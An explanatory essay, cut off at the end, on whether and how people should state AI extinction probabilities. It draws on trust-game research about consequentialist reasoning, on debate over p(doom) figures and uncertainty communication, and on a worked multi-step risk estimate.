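# Presenting AI risk arguments as calculations or as commitments

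## Why people distrust those who weigh harms, and which AI risk statements are exposed

Many AI researchers, and several people who run AI companies, think advanced AI could cause human extinction. They often express this belief as an extinction probability, or p(doom), which is a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Some then weigh the danger against the benefits they expect from AI, usually by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results to get an expected value. People who build AI despite believing it is dangerous also have to explain why they build it, and they often say that someone less careful would otherwise build it first.

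Economists and engineers weigh harms all the time, but to other people this can sound cold. Psychologists have found that people often lose trust in someone who endorses harming some people to achieve a better overall outcome. This "trust penalty" matters to anyone who speaks publicly about AI risk, if audiences hear that kind of endorsement in what they say. The research used invented dilemmas, money games played for cents, and survey questions about the pandemic. Participants never judged a person talking about AI risk, so applying the findings to AI requires further argument.

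The standard example is the footbridge dilemma. A runaway trolley is heading for five workers. A man called Adam stands on a footbridge over the track, next to a very large stranger, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push the stranger into its path. The stranger would die and the five would live. Consequentialist reasoning judges an act only by its outcomes, and one death is a better outcome than five, so Adam should push. Rule-based reasoning, which philosophers call deontological, treats some acts as required or forbidden even when breaking the rule would bring a better outcome. On that view Adam may not kill a bystander, whatever the count. (Utilitarianism is the best-known consequentialist theory, and many psychologists use its name for the answer "push".)

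### The trust-game experiments

Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, tested how people judge someone based on their answer to the dilemma. Participants, Americans recruited online, read that another person thought Adam should push because "it is better to save five lives rather than one", or that he should not because "killing people is just wrong, even if it has good consequences". They rated that person's character. In most of the experiments they also played a trust game, in which the participant gets a small sum and may send any part of it to a partner. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, and the partner decides how much to give back. The participant gains only if the partner returns more than the participant sent, so the amount sent serves as a measure of trust.

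In the first experiment, 195 people rated the rule-follower as more moral and more trustworthy than the consequentialist, with effect sizes (Cohen's d) of 1.10 and 1.07. Cohen's d is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores; by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. In an experiment with real money, 144 participants each met only one kind of partner, and they sent 59% of their stake to the rule-follower and 40% to the consequentialist, a d of 0.46. In a repeat with 740 people, about half of them on the footbridge case, the d was 0.31 for money sent and 0.89 for rated trustworthiness, so people judged the consequentialist more harshly in their ratings than with their money. The series included nine experiments and more than 2,400 participants, according to the University of Oxford's *Study helps explain why we favour a black and white approach*. FORRT's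 *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one repeat by another team, Bostyn and Roets in 2017, which confirmed the main finding.

The penalty for consequentialists varied across versions of the trolley case, even though the arithmetic was the same. When Adam could drop the stranger through a trapdoor instead of shoving him, the penalty was smaller but remained, with participants sending 67% of their money to the rule-follower and 56% to the consequentialist. When he could throw a switch to divert the trolley onto a side track where one worker stood, the difference in money disappeared, and in the larger experiment 64% said they would rather play with the consequentialist. In the footbridge case, the stranger's body is the means of stopping the trolley, whereas the worker's death is a side effect of a plan that would work just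 as well if nobody were on the side track.

Consent also affected trust. In another case, a soldier is caught in a trap, and his commander can kill him or leave him for the enemy to torture to death. Participants put more trust in people who respected the soldier's wishes, even if that meant endorsing the killing. When a judgment respected his wishes, the reason behind it (less suffering overall, a duty to the man, a rule against killing) made no detectable difference to trust. This case is more relevant to AI than the trolley cases because it suggests that listeners attend first to what a speaker would do to people, and to the style of the justification only when they dislike the answer.

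None of this shows that rule-followers deserve the extra trust. Capraro and colleagues (2018), in *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma*, measured what people did as the receiving partner in the game and what others expected of them. Participants expected those who refused the trapdoor to be more trustworthy, but they were no more trustworthy than the others. Whether a lab leader loses trust for weighing harms may therefore be a poor guide to whether that leader is reliable.

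### Leaders, strangers and the pandemic

Consequentialism requires people to be willing to do harm and to give a stranger's welfare the same weight as a relative's. In *The costs of being consequentialist*, Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018) tested these two requirements separately, calling them instrumental harm and impartial beneficence, in four studies with 2,086 participants. In the largest study, people could send a partner up to 30 cents. They sent an average of 20.1 cents to a partner who rejected sacrificing one person for many and 17.2 cents to one who endorsed it (d = 0.23). The researchers tested impartial beneficence with milder cases, such as a woman who must choose between paying for her grandson's car repair and giving $500 to a vaccination charity. In those cases, the average amounts sent to the two kinds of partner were 18.5 and 18.6 cents.

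A further study replaced the trust game with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate. When the partner had rejected the sacrifice, 73% of participants cooperated, compared with 57% when the partner had endorsed it. The choice between family and strangers again made no difference. The money measure warrants some caution, though. In the largest study, the effect appeared in a dilemma about testing a vaccine on lab assistants but not in the footbridge case, perhaps because online participants had seen that case too often.

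Participants' judgments also depended on the person's social role. They thought that someone who put strangers before family would make a worse friend and spouse, but an equally good or better president. Endorsing instrumental harm lowered the ratings for every role, including president. Most people know the heads of AI companies from a distance, as they know politicians, so the ratings for president are the better guide to how the public will judge them.

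Everett, Colombatto and colleagues (2021) tested this with real policy disputes in *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis*. In November and December 2020 they recruited 24,809 people in 22 countries, of whom 23,929 remained after exclusions, and showed them arguments from unnamed leaders. Three disputes involved instrumental harm: whether to favour younger patients for scarce ventilators, whether to consider lifting a lockdown, and whether to make contact-tracing devices compulsory. Two involved impartial beneficence: whether to send medicine or protective equipment to whichever country needed it most. On a seven-point scale, trust averaged 3.35 for leaders who endorsed the harm and 4.95 for those who rejected it. In the disputes over medicine and equipment, people trusted the impartial leaders more, at 4.51 against 3.98 for those who put their home country first.

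Participants also voted for a leader to handle a group's charitable donation, knowing that the winner could pocket some of it. Only 28% chose the leader who endorsed instrumental harm, while 60% chose the impartial one. After the researchers adjusted for participants' backgrounds and own policy views, the figures fell to 21% and 50%, so voters still penalized the leader who endorsed harm but no longer favored the impartial one. One of the two preregistered statistical models of the vote missed its significance threshold, although all the alternatives showed effects in the same direction.

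Two details make this study more relevant to AI than the trolley studies. First, the trust rating included a question about the leader's advice on other issues, so a stance on ventilators reduced the leader's credibility elsewhere. Second, the lockdown argument involves no physical force and no identifiable victim. The leader says that "Preventing deaths from COVID isn't all that matters" and that long restrictions would do more damage to well-being overall. This is an ordinary policy trade-off, and it still reduced trust. However, the leaders were fictional and unnamed, and the researchers point out that people judge real leaders partly on their records.

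The most recent experiments involve AI, but as the adviser. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* summarises four preregistered studies by Simon Myers and Jim Everett, published in 2025, with 2,604 participants. Participants trusted both human and AI advisers less when their moral advice was consequentialist. The loss of trust extended to advice based on impartial beneficence, which fits poorly with the pandemic results and suggests that impartiality doesn't reliably earn extra trust.

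### Why a rule-follower seems the safer partner

The main explanation is predictability. In a conversation in Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described it from the partner's side: a consequentialist might, in some circumstances, decide to break the rule when dealing with me. If someone would never steal, I can predict their behaviour without knowing what they stand to gain. Someone who decides case by case may be just as decent, but I have to guess how they will weigh the harms and benefits, and they may decide that harming me is justified.

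Turpin, Walker and colleagues (2020), in *The Search for Predictable Moral Partners*, tested the idea on 1,457 Americans and 81 Dani people of Papua. Participants compared a rule-follower, who let five people come to harm, with a consequentialist, who sacrificed one person to save them. They judged the consequentialist both less predictable and less moral. When the researchers made the consequentialist seem more predictable, the preference for the rule-follower disappeared, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *People want predictability in their moral partners* (2021). Passages in Daily Nous' *Deontologists, Utilitarians, and Predictability* (2021) add that perceived predictability still mattered after the researchers controlled for what participants themselves would have done.

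If this is right, speakers can reason about outcomes and still keep people's trust, but they have to give people some way of knowing what to expect. It is less clear exactly what people want to know. Turpin told the magazine PsyPost, in *Moral impressions about people are influenced by perceptions of their predictability*, that "predictable" might mean consistent, reliable or simply easy to understand. An AI company could achieve one of these without the others. For example, it could publish a rule that is easy to understand right away, but it would have to keep that rule for years to be consistent.

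A rival explanation is that people distrust those who weigh harms because they seem unfeeling. David Pizarro, who co-authored the 2016 experiments, says in Scientific American's *Why We Love Moral Rigidity* that people look at decisions for signs of motive and emotion, and want a leader to show that a hard trade-off was not made callously. The 2016 experiments offer some support for this, since participants judged a consequentialist's morality less harshly if that person had found the decision very difficult (d = 0.55). But they did not send such a person significantly more money, so showing reluctance may improve a speaker's image without changing how people treat the speaker. *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment* reports that people associate rule-based answers with warmth and consequentialist answers with competence. The studies by Everett, Faber and colleagues cast doubt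 on the link with competence, since participants there rated the person who endorsed a sacrifice as less competent too.

Predictability does not easily explain the side-track case. A person who would throw the switch bases the decision on the outcome just as much as a person who would push, yet participants did not trust the switch-thrower less. One possible explanation is that about 73% of participants would have thrown the switch themselves, and it is easy to predict someone who does what you would have done.

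### Agreement as the competing explanation

The most serious challenge to the whole finding comes from *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets, 2023), which gave participants 32 versions of a single dilemma. Gas is leaking into a hospital room full of patients, and a doctor can have it vented into a room where one soldier stands guard. Each participant played eight trust games, four with partners who favoured venting the gas and four with partners who opposed it. The researchers recruited 1,400 people and analysed 930. They excluded most of the others because of a comprehension question they later thought was confusing, but the main results were the same with or without these exclusions.

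Trust depended most on whether the participant agreed with the partner. Out of ten credits, participants who would vent the gas themselves gave about 2.7 more to a partner who would vent it than to one who would not. Participants who would not vent it gave about 1.5 fewer to a partner who would than to one who would not. Most participants favoured venting, so consequentialist partners received more credits on average, reversing the trust penalty.

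Features of the case made a smaller difference. Participants trusted the consequentialist more, and the rule-follower less, when venting the gas would save ten patients rather than three. Trust also shifted towards the consequentialist when the gas was deadly rather than causing a week of excruciating pain, perhaps because deadly gas threatened the patients' lives as well as the soldier's. It made no difference whether the soldier's exposure was a means or a side effect, or whether the doctor had caused the leak. The difference between acting and failing to act mattered only in the full sample, before exclusions.

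The null result on means and side effects conflicts with the trolley experiments, where that distinction seemed decisive. Part of the conflict is statistical, because the model held each participant's own answer constant. If a feature changed trust by changing what participants thought was right, the analysis would partly hide that effect, as Bostyn and colleagues acknowledge. They also used only one dilemma, in which most participants chose the consequentialist answer. But their pilot study found the same agreement effect in the footbridge dilemma, where most people refuse to push.

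The 2016 team considered agreement as an explanation for the trust penalty and rejected it, because participants who favoured pushing did not consistently prefer partners who agreed with them. The pandemic researchers adjusted for participants' own policy views and still found a clear penalty. It seems that disagreement accounts for a good part of the penalty and that some of it remains when disagreement is set aside. The audience's own view of the trade-off therefore matters at least as much as how the speaker reasons. The risk of losing trust is greatest where most listeners would refuse the trade, where the benefit looks small, and where the people who bear the harm never agreed to it.

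### Three kinds of AI risk statement

People who talk about AI risk tend to conflate three kinds of claim. An estimate is a claim about how likely something is, as in "the chance of extinction is 10%". A decision rule is a claim about how to choose, as in "the expected benefit is larger, so we should go ahead". A defence of one's own conduct is a claim that the speaker is right to do what they are doing. The best-known defence is the replacement argument, the claim that refusing to build AI is pointless or harmful because someone else, perhaps less careful, will build it anyway.

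The experiments tested the endorsement of harm. They did not test the use of numbers. The materials of the 2018 studies make this plain, because the rule-follower in the footbridge case does the same sum as the consequentialist. That person grants that pushing the man would "save more lives" and then says that killing is wrong. Participants never compared a speaker who used figures with a speaker who avoided them. (Research on people who visibly calculate before they cooperate comes nearer to that question, and belongs with expected-value reasoning.)

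Statements defending the speaker's own conduct are therefore the most exposed to distrust. The speaker is taking part in something they say endangers people who never consented, and justifies it by a better overall result. Those are the main elements of the footbridge judgment, though the match is imperfect. The harm is a risk, not a certainty, and no AI company needs anyone's death as a means to its ends. A catastrophe would be a side effect, like the death in the trolley case where the trolley is diverted onto a side track.

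The replacement argument, that someone else will build the dangerous system regardless, can also change how a listener sees the case. A listener who accepts it may see the careful developer as a person at the switch, trying to steer a trolley that already threatens everybody, while one who doubts it sees a person on the footbridge trying to justify pushing the stranger off. The hospital experiment's result may not carry over to AI developers. Participants did not hold the leak against the doctor who had caused it, but that doctor had set off an explosion by accident while repairing the building, and AI companies build their systems on purpose.

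Decision rules are exposed to distrust only in some forms. A leader who says "the expected benefit is larger" approves of a trade without saying who loses by it. In the pandemic study, leaders who appealed to the greatest overall good lost trust when they argued for reopening but gained it when they argued for sharing medicine. Similarly, an AI leader who argues that the benefits justify a risk to everyone alive is probably more exposed than one who argues that the benefits should reach poor countries as quickly as rich ones.

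The Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics' *Want to be popular?*, by two of the 2016 experimenters, suggests that the form of an argument might matter even where nobody comes to harm. It predicts that a politician who defends gay marriage as a fundamental right would seem more trustworthy than one who points to its economic or social benefits. The two experimenters had not tested this, and their own soldier case gives some reason to doubt it, because the reasons made no difference there once the answer respected the man's wishes.

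Estimating a risk does not mean endorsing it. A campaigner who wants advanced AI banned to reduce the danger can give the same 10% estimate as a developer. For the trust penalty to apply, listeners would have to take the number itself as a sign of a calculating person, and none of these experiments shows that they do. An estimate from the head of a company building the technology is different, because listeners can conclude that the company is going ahead despite a one-in-ten risk. They may then judge the speaker as they would someone defending that decision, even though the speaker has not defended it.

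## Stating a probability of extinction

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, announced on X that he had resigned and was leaving the AI industry. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human.) The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, publicly supported him. Hubinger wrote that "AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) notes that this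 was his personal estimate, not a company forecast.

Coxon's post passed 150 million views. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people saw Hubinger's reply as either a "nightmare communications gaffe" or a "calculated dose of fear marketing", weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Others outside the labs simply took it as a warning. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

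These readings are mostly about Hubinger's motive. People who call the post a gaffe think he meant it and should have kept quiet. People who call it marketing think he had something to sell, and those who call it a warning think he meant it and somebody should act. You can hold any of these views without having an opinion on whether 10% is right.

The number was not new. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, had already said 10% to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Earlier resignations with similar warnings had reached far fewer people. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) counted 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI in 2024 and roughly 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. He attributes the difference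 to timing, since the public had by then turned against data centres, and perhaps to a cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep meeting it. He notes that the size of an audience is not evidence that a claim is credible. View counts also do not show whether people trusted the speakers more or less afterwards.

### The same number from different speakers

Listeners can't check a probability of extinction, so they look at the person offering it and ask what that person stands to gain.

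Stating a probability of extinction is easiest for an outside researcher with no stake in an AI company. In the same week, Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction was not an unreasonable estimate, while the AI researcher Gary Marcus said he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills everyone. Listeners could weigh the two men's judgement without also wondering why either of them was building AI.

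A departing employee can point to the money they gave up by leaving. According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, Coxon said he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested and had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Scholars of argument call evidence that goes against a speaker's own interest "reluctant testimony". In one experiment, reluctant and neutral sources were both more persuasive than biased ones and did not differ significantly from each other. In three other experiments, participants trusted a politician who praised an opponent more than one who attacked the opponent or praised himself, whatever the politician's party. So giving up money can free a speaker from suspicion and make him as credible as a neutral expert. It probably doesn't make him more credible than one, and it has no bearing on whether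 he can forecast.

Hubinger's position is more awkward, because people disagree about whether his warning serves his interests. Saying that your employer's product might kill everyone seems to go against them, and it did create trouble for Anthropic when David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, called for the company's share sale to stop until someone had investigated. But critics quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* say that the companies exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that protects them from smaller rivals. Listeners who believe these critics will think Hubinger is biased.

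Hubinger also still works at Anthropic, and the computer scientist Cal Newport reacted to this in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had described their product as a weapon of mass destruction and then "declared that they have no interest in stopping". Neither Hubinger nor his colleague Samuel Marks wrote that he had no interest in stopping in the posts Newport quotes. Newport inferred this from their continuing the work, and so treated an estimate as a defence of going ahead.

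The closest experiment on speakers whose conduct conflicts with their warning comes from climate science. In *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) had 3,646 Americans read about a leading climate researcher who urges an audience to use less energy and recommends a policy. An audience member then asks about the researcher's own home, which is either modest, with efficient appliances and a green energy supplier, or large, with a high energy bill. On a scale from −1 to +1, his credibility averaged +0.51 with the modest home and +0.07 with the large one. People were also more likely to support his policy when his footprint was low. In a second study, a researcher who had reformed his habits regained most of the lost credibility.

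The comparison somewhat overstates the effect, because one of the six credibility questions asked directly whether the researcher's behaviour matched his advice. The analogy is also loose, because the climate researcher ignores his own advice, whereas an AI developer may believe that building carefully is the way to reduce the danger. That argument needs its own defence. Still, the experiment gives developers a reason to expect questions about their conduct as soon as they state a probability of extinction, and to have an answer ready.

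### The case against giving a number

Some critics think nobody should publish these figures. The engineer Jake Gold argued this a week after Hubinger's post, in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026). He says that when the public hears "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic, they assume an expert has worked it out from evidence. Epidemiologists in the pandemic had earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology to work from, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold accepts that AI poses serious risks and that people should warn about them, but thinks they can do so without a made-up probability.

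The journalist Amanda Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026). She quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued in 2024 that people forecasting AI extinction "aren't drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches better than anyone else's. She argues that averaging many hunches doesn't help, because the average is based on no more data than the hunches themselves. She points to a 2022 exercise in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and forecasters about threats to humanity. In nearly every group, individual estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0% to about 75%, and the highest group median was 4.75%.

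Even some people who give estimates consider them guesses. Hinton told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is "just making a wild guess". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* includes that remark next to his own estimate of 10% to 20%.

The critics are right that these numbers are not measurements and that a bare percentage can be mistaken for one. But the lack of data counts as much against an estimate of 0.1% as against one of 10%, and a government that does nothing because the figure is "made up" is acting as if the risk were close to zero. A person who says that the danger is serious enough to justify new laws has made some judgement of how likely it is, and leaving out the number only hides that judgement from the listener.

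### The case for giving one

People interpret words such as "likely" and "unlikely" quite differently, according to earlier research cited in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020). Two officials can agree that AI poses "a serious risk" when one has 1% in mind and the other 40%. If they stated numbers, they would notice the difference at once, but otherwise they may not notice it until they have to decide how much to spend on the risk.

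Candour is another reason to state a probability. Suppose an interviewer asks an AI researcher how likely extinction is, and the researcher, who privately thinks 10%, answers that the company takes safety very seriously. The answer may be true, but viewers will probably conclude that the risk is much smaller than the researcher believes. Coxon accused many executives of softening their phrasing in this way. An AI company might reply that everybody expects spin from companies. *'Sneaky' Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication*, an essay on the ethics of health campaigns, considers a similar excuse and grants it only some weight. The essay argues that when communicators can't tell whether people expect persuasion or plain information, they should assume people expect information, because misleading someone who trusts you is the worse mistake.

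Neither argument supports stating a p(doom) without defining the outcome and the period, because the number can then be as unclear as a vague word. "Doom" might mean that everyone dies, that civilisation collapses, or that people survive but lose control of their future, and the period might be five years or two hundred. A comment under the forum post *Stop talking about p(doom)* gives an example. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, meaning that humans will probably lose power to AI. Bob puts the chance of that at 95%, but he takes "doom" to mean death, so he says 5%. Alice concludes that Bob is an optimist, although he is more pessimistic than she is about the outcome she had in mind.

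The post argues for dropping the term. It says that explicit probabilities and AI extinction both sound strange to most people, and that an audience faced with both will reject both. It recommends telling general audiences "It's risky" or that "we're gambling with our lives", and giving people who are comfortable with probability an exact description of the event. The wording for general audiences is very close to what Coxon wrote, without any number, in the post that reached 150 million views. The advice is sensible for an audience that has never heard how AI could cause a catastrophe, because they need an explanation before a percentage, but it doesn't help a speaker who has just been asked for the percentage.

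### Lohn's alternatives to a single probability

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks the problem is asking for a probability at all. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), he distinguishes randomness from ignorance. If you know what is on each face of a die, the only uncertainty is which face will come up, and probability describes that well. He argues that with extinction from AI, we mostly don't know what is on the faces.

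Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You could say the chance of a star is 1/3, because a third of the sides you have seen have one. "Belief" measures how strongly the evidence supports a star, and it is 1/6 because you know of only one star among six sides. "Plausibility" measures how far a star remains possible, and it is 4/6 because you can rule out only two sides. Both terms come from a branch of mathematics called evidence theory. The gap between the two numbers is the share of sides you haven't seen.

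For AI, Lohn suggests that experts give three numbers that add up to one: their certainty that catastrophe will happen (C), their certainty that it won't (N), and their ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the ordinary probability is C / (C + N). An expert who says "25%" could hold the triplet [C, N, I] = [0.25, 0.75, 0] if they know all they need to and think catastrophe fairly unlikely, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] if they have almost no evidence either way. A minister might prepare for a known danger after hearing the first triplet, but pay for research after hearing the second.

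The method can also locate a disagreement. In one study that Lohn cites, a sceptical group put the risk of AI catastrophe at 0.001 and a concerned group at 0.25, a 250-fold difference. He shows that the two groups could in principle have identical Belief in catastrophe, with triplets of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then disagree only about the evidence against it and about how much they don't know. (He doubts that this was true of these particular groups, since the concerned one found the arguments for catastrophe more convincing.)

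The calculations become less reassuring when Lohn combines experts' opinions. If two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and the rest of each opinion is ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − (0.85 × 0.80) = 0.32. This is higher than either expert's own Belief because each adds some evidence for catastrophe and neither adds any against. If the rest is instead certainty that there will be no catastrophe, they agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, and the remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule, a standard one, divides the conflict between catastrophe and safety in proportion to their weights, which gives a Belief of 0.03 / 0.71, or about 0.04. Yager's rule, also standard, counts the conflict as ignorance, which leaves Belief at 0.03 and raises Plausibility to 0.32. The same two statements can therefore produce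 a combined Belief from 3% to 32%, depending on what the experts meant by the remainder and which rule the analyst prefers.

Lohn acknowledges this, and also that his numbers are as subjective as the probabilities they would replace. Forecasters also have much more practice with probabilities than with triplets. The conversion from triplet to probability is also a problem, because it ignores I, the ignorance term, altogether. Another common convention, splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, would turn [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] into about 50%.

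Public speakers face a further problem, because these words already have everyday meanings. "Extinction is 99.7% plausible" correctly reports the second triplet above, but few listeners would take it as an admission of ignorance. Lohn's practical recommendation is easier to use in a speech than his notation. He wants policymakers to keep asking for the probability, and also to ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. A speaker can answer both added questions in ordinary sentences without being asked.

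### Whether numbers and ranges reduce trust

Experiments suggest that experts can admit uncertainty without looking much less competent if they say how large the uncertainty is, though many experts fear otherwise.

Van der Bles and her co-authors ran four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. Everyone given the unemployment text read that 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were out of work. One group also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and another read a verbal caveat that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The verbal caveat reduced trust in the number (d = 0.75) and, to a lesser extent, in the people who wrote the report (d = 0.28). The range had no significant effect on either. Across the four online experiments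 combined, ranges slightly reduced trust in the numbers (d = 0.15) and barely affected trust in the source (d = 0.03). Verbal caveats reduced trust in the numbers (d = 0.55) and in the source (d = 0.21) by more.

On the BBC site, some readers saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and others saw the same figure followed by "between 3.7% and 4.1%". The second group noticed the uncertainty but trusted the number and the statisticians just as much as the first. The result was similar for figures on immigration, an issue that divides the British public. People's views on immigration affected how far they trusted the figures, but not how they responded to the range. A later survey of 10,519 people about COVID-19 statistics, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023), again found that a range may slightly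 lower trust in the number but has no effect on trust in the source.

Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons studied forecasts, which are closer to the AI case. Their *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018) reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants, most of whom had to predict the results of sports games after getting advice. The researchers varied the adviser's confidence separately from the certainty of the forecast. Some advisers said "I am not sure" before predicting that the Chicago Cubs, a baseball team, would win, and some gave uncertain forecasts ("There is a 57 percent chance"), as worded in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020). Participants gave lower ratings to advisers who were "not sure". But they rated the 57% forecast higher than the flat prediction that the Cubs would win, according to the extracts in *Decision-makers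 don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022). When they had to choose between an adviser who gave an approximate chance and one who gave a certain prediction, more than 80% chose the approximate chance. However, people liked forecasts that used "probably" less than flat predictions.

People also seem willing to follow uncertain advice. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (2023), Gaertig and Simmons asked 17,615 people in 12 studies to predict sports results, other people's preferences or deaths from COVID-19, and then showed them an adviser's or a model's best guess. In all but one study, people were somewhat more likely to adopt that guess if it came with a range, and the width of the range made no difference.

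If these results carry over, a speaker does better with "about one in ten" than with "there is some risk, but nobody really knows". But they may carry over only in part. Unemployment statistics come from large surveys, and Gaertig and Simmons took their forecasts and ranges from betting markets, past games and published models, whereas an honest speaker on extinction has to admit that the evidence is thin. That admission may reduce trust. In three experiments on a public health topic, with 6,489 participants, *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* found that people reacted more strongly to signs that the evidence was poor than to signs that it was good. A review of 48 experiments on science communication found that error ranges and probabilities had only neutral or positive effects, whereas most of the harmful effects came from reports that experts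 disagreed. Experts disagree enormously about the risk of extinction from AI, and a speaker who leaves that out is misleading people.

The audience may matter too. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, report that people who like to think things through see a moderately confident adviser as more expert than a highly confident one. This suggests that a hedged estimate may be received better by a parliamentary committee than on X. Baseball fans can check an adviser's forecast once the game ends, but nobody would be left to check a forecast of human extinction that came true.

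The largest difference, though, is moral, because the statisticians in these experiments had not caused the unemployment they were reporting. This makes the results most useful to outside researchers and campaigners. For people who work at AI companies, the results suggest that the percentage will do little damage by itself, but they don't show how listeners will react to a speaker who is still building AI.

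### What to include with the number

A speaker who decides to give a probability should be able to supply seven things with it.

1. The event. "Everyone dies" and "people permanently lose control" need separate numbers.
2. The horizon, preferably as a date, because "within ten years" moves every time someone repeats it.
3. The conditions. Is this the risk if companies and governments carry on as they are, or does it already allow for new laws and better safety research?
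4. The basis, which for extinction will be personal judgement, along with the main evidence on each side.
5. A range, and whether other experts fall outside it.
6. What would change the estimate. Someone who can't think of anything that would move the number probably isn't estimating.
7. What the speaker is doing about it. For an employee of an AI company this includes the fact that the company is still building.

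Hubinger's post did better on this list than much of the criticism implied. He named the event, gave a time horizon and made clear that the number was his own. He didn't state any conditions or explain the basis for his estimate, and ">10%" has no upper limit, so it could mean 11% or 90%. Fewer people saw his most useful context, a line reported in Nairobi Law Monthly in which he called the risk from existing models "low" and said he worried about future systems that might improve themselves. His only comment on Anthropic's conduct was that the company was "trying its best", which readers couldn't check.

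Speakers who can't fill in the first three items should describe what they fear without giving a number. This isn't evasive, because they don't yet have an estimate to withhold.

### A worked example

Breaking an estimate into steps makes most of these items easier to supply. Suppose that an invented researcher thinks extinction would come about through a loss of control over superintelligence. She gives a probability of 0.5 that somebody builds superintelligence within ten years. If somebody does, she gives 0.4 that people lose control of it, and if they lose control, 0.5 that everyone dies, with all of this happening inside the ten years. Multiplying gives

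0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10, or 10%.

A 10% risk over the decade is about 1.05% a year at a constant rate, because 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105. The yearly figure sounds much milder, so a speaker who switches between the two should say that they are the same estimate. Assuming a constant rate also misrepresents the researcher's view. Nobody has built superintelligence yet, so on her reasoning the risk this year is far below 1% and most of the danger comes later.

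All three inputs are judgements, and modest changes to them move the result a long way.

| Change | Superintelligence built | Control lost | Extinction follows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 10% |
| Better methods of control | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Faster progress | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 16% |
| Loss of control rarely kills everyone | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2% |
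| Every input 0.1 lower | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 4.8% |
| Every input 0.1 higher | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 18% |

Few people could claim to know any of these inputs to within 0.1, so the researcher should say "roughly 5% to 18%" rather than "10.0%" or any similarly precise figure. Even that range allows only for errors of 0.1 in each step, and not for the possibility that the steps themselves are wrong, for instance because somebody uses AI to make a biological weapon long before anyone builds superintelligence.

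Listing the steps also shows where researchers with the same total disagree. A second researcher might put superintelligence at 0.8 and loss of control at 0.25, and a third might put them at 0.25 and 0.8. If both keep 0.5 for the last step, both arrive at 10%. But the second expects superintelligence soon and thinks people will probably manage it, while the third doubts it is coming soon and thinks it would almost certainly escape control. They would give a government quite different advice. The first researcher's numbers imply a 20% chance of losing control (0.5 × 0.4) and a 10% chance of extinction, and she could honestly give either as her "p(doom)".

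Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make almost any outcome look unlikely, because each uncertain step lowers the total. Five steps at 60% each give a total below 8%. An estimate should use few steps, and the probability of each step should assume that the earlier ones have already happened.

Suppose that the researcher works at an AI company and has so far said only "10%". In full, her estimate might read:

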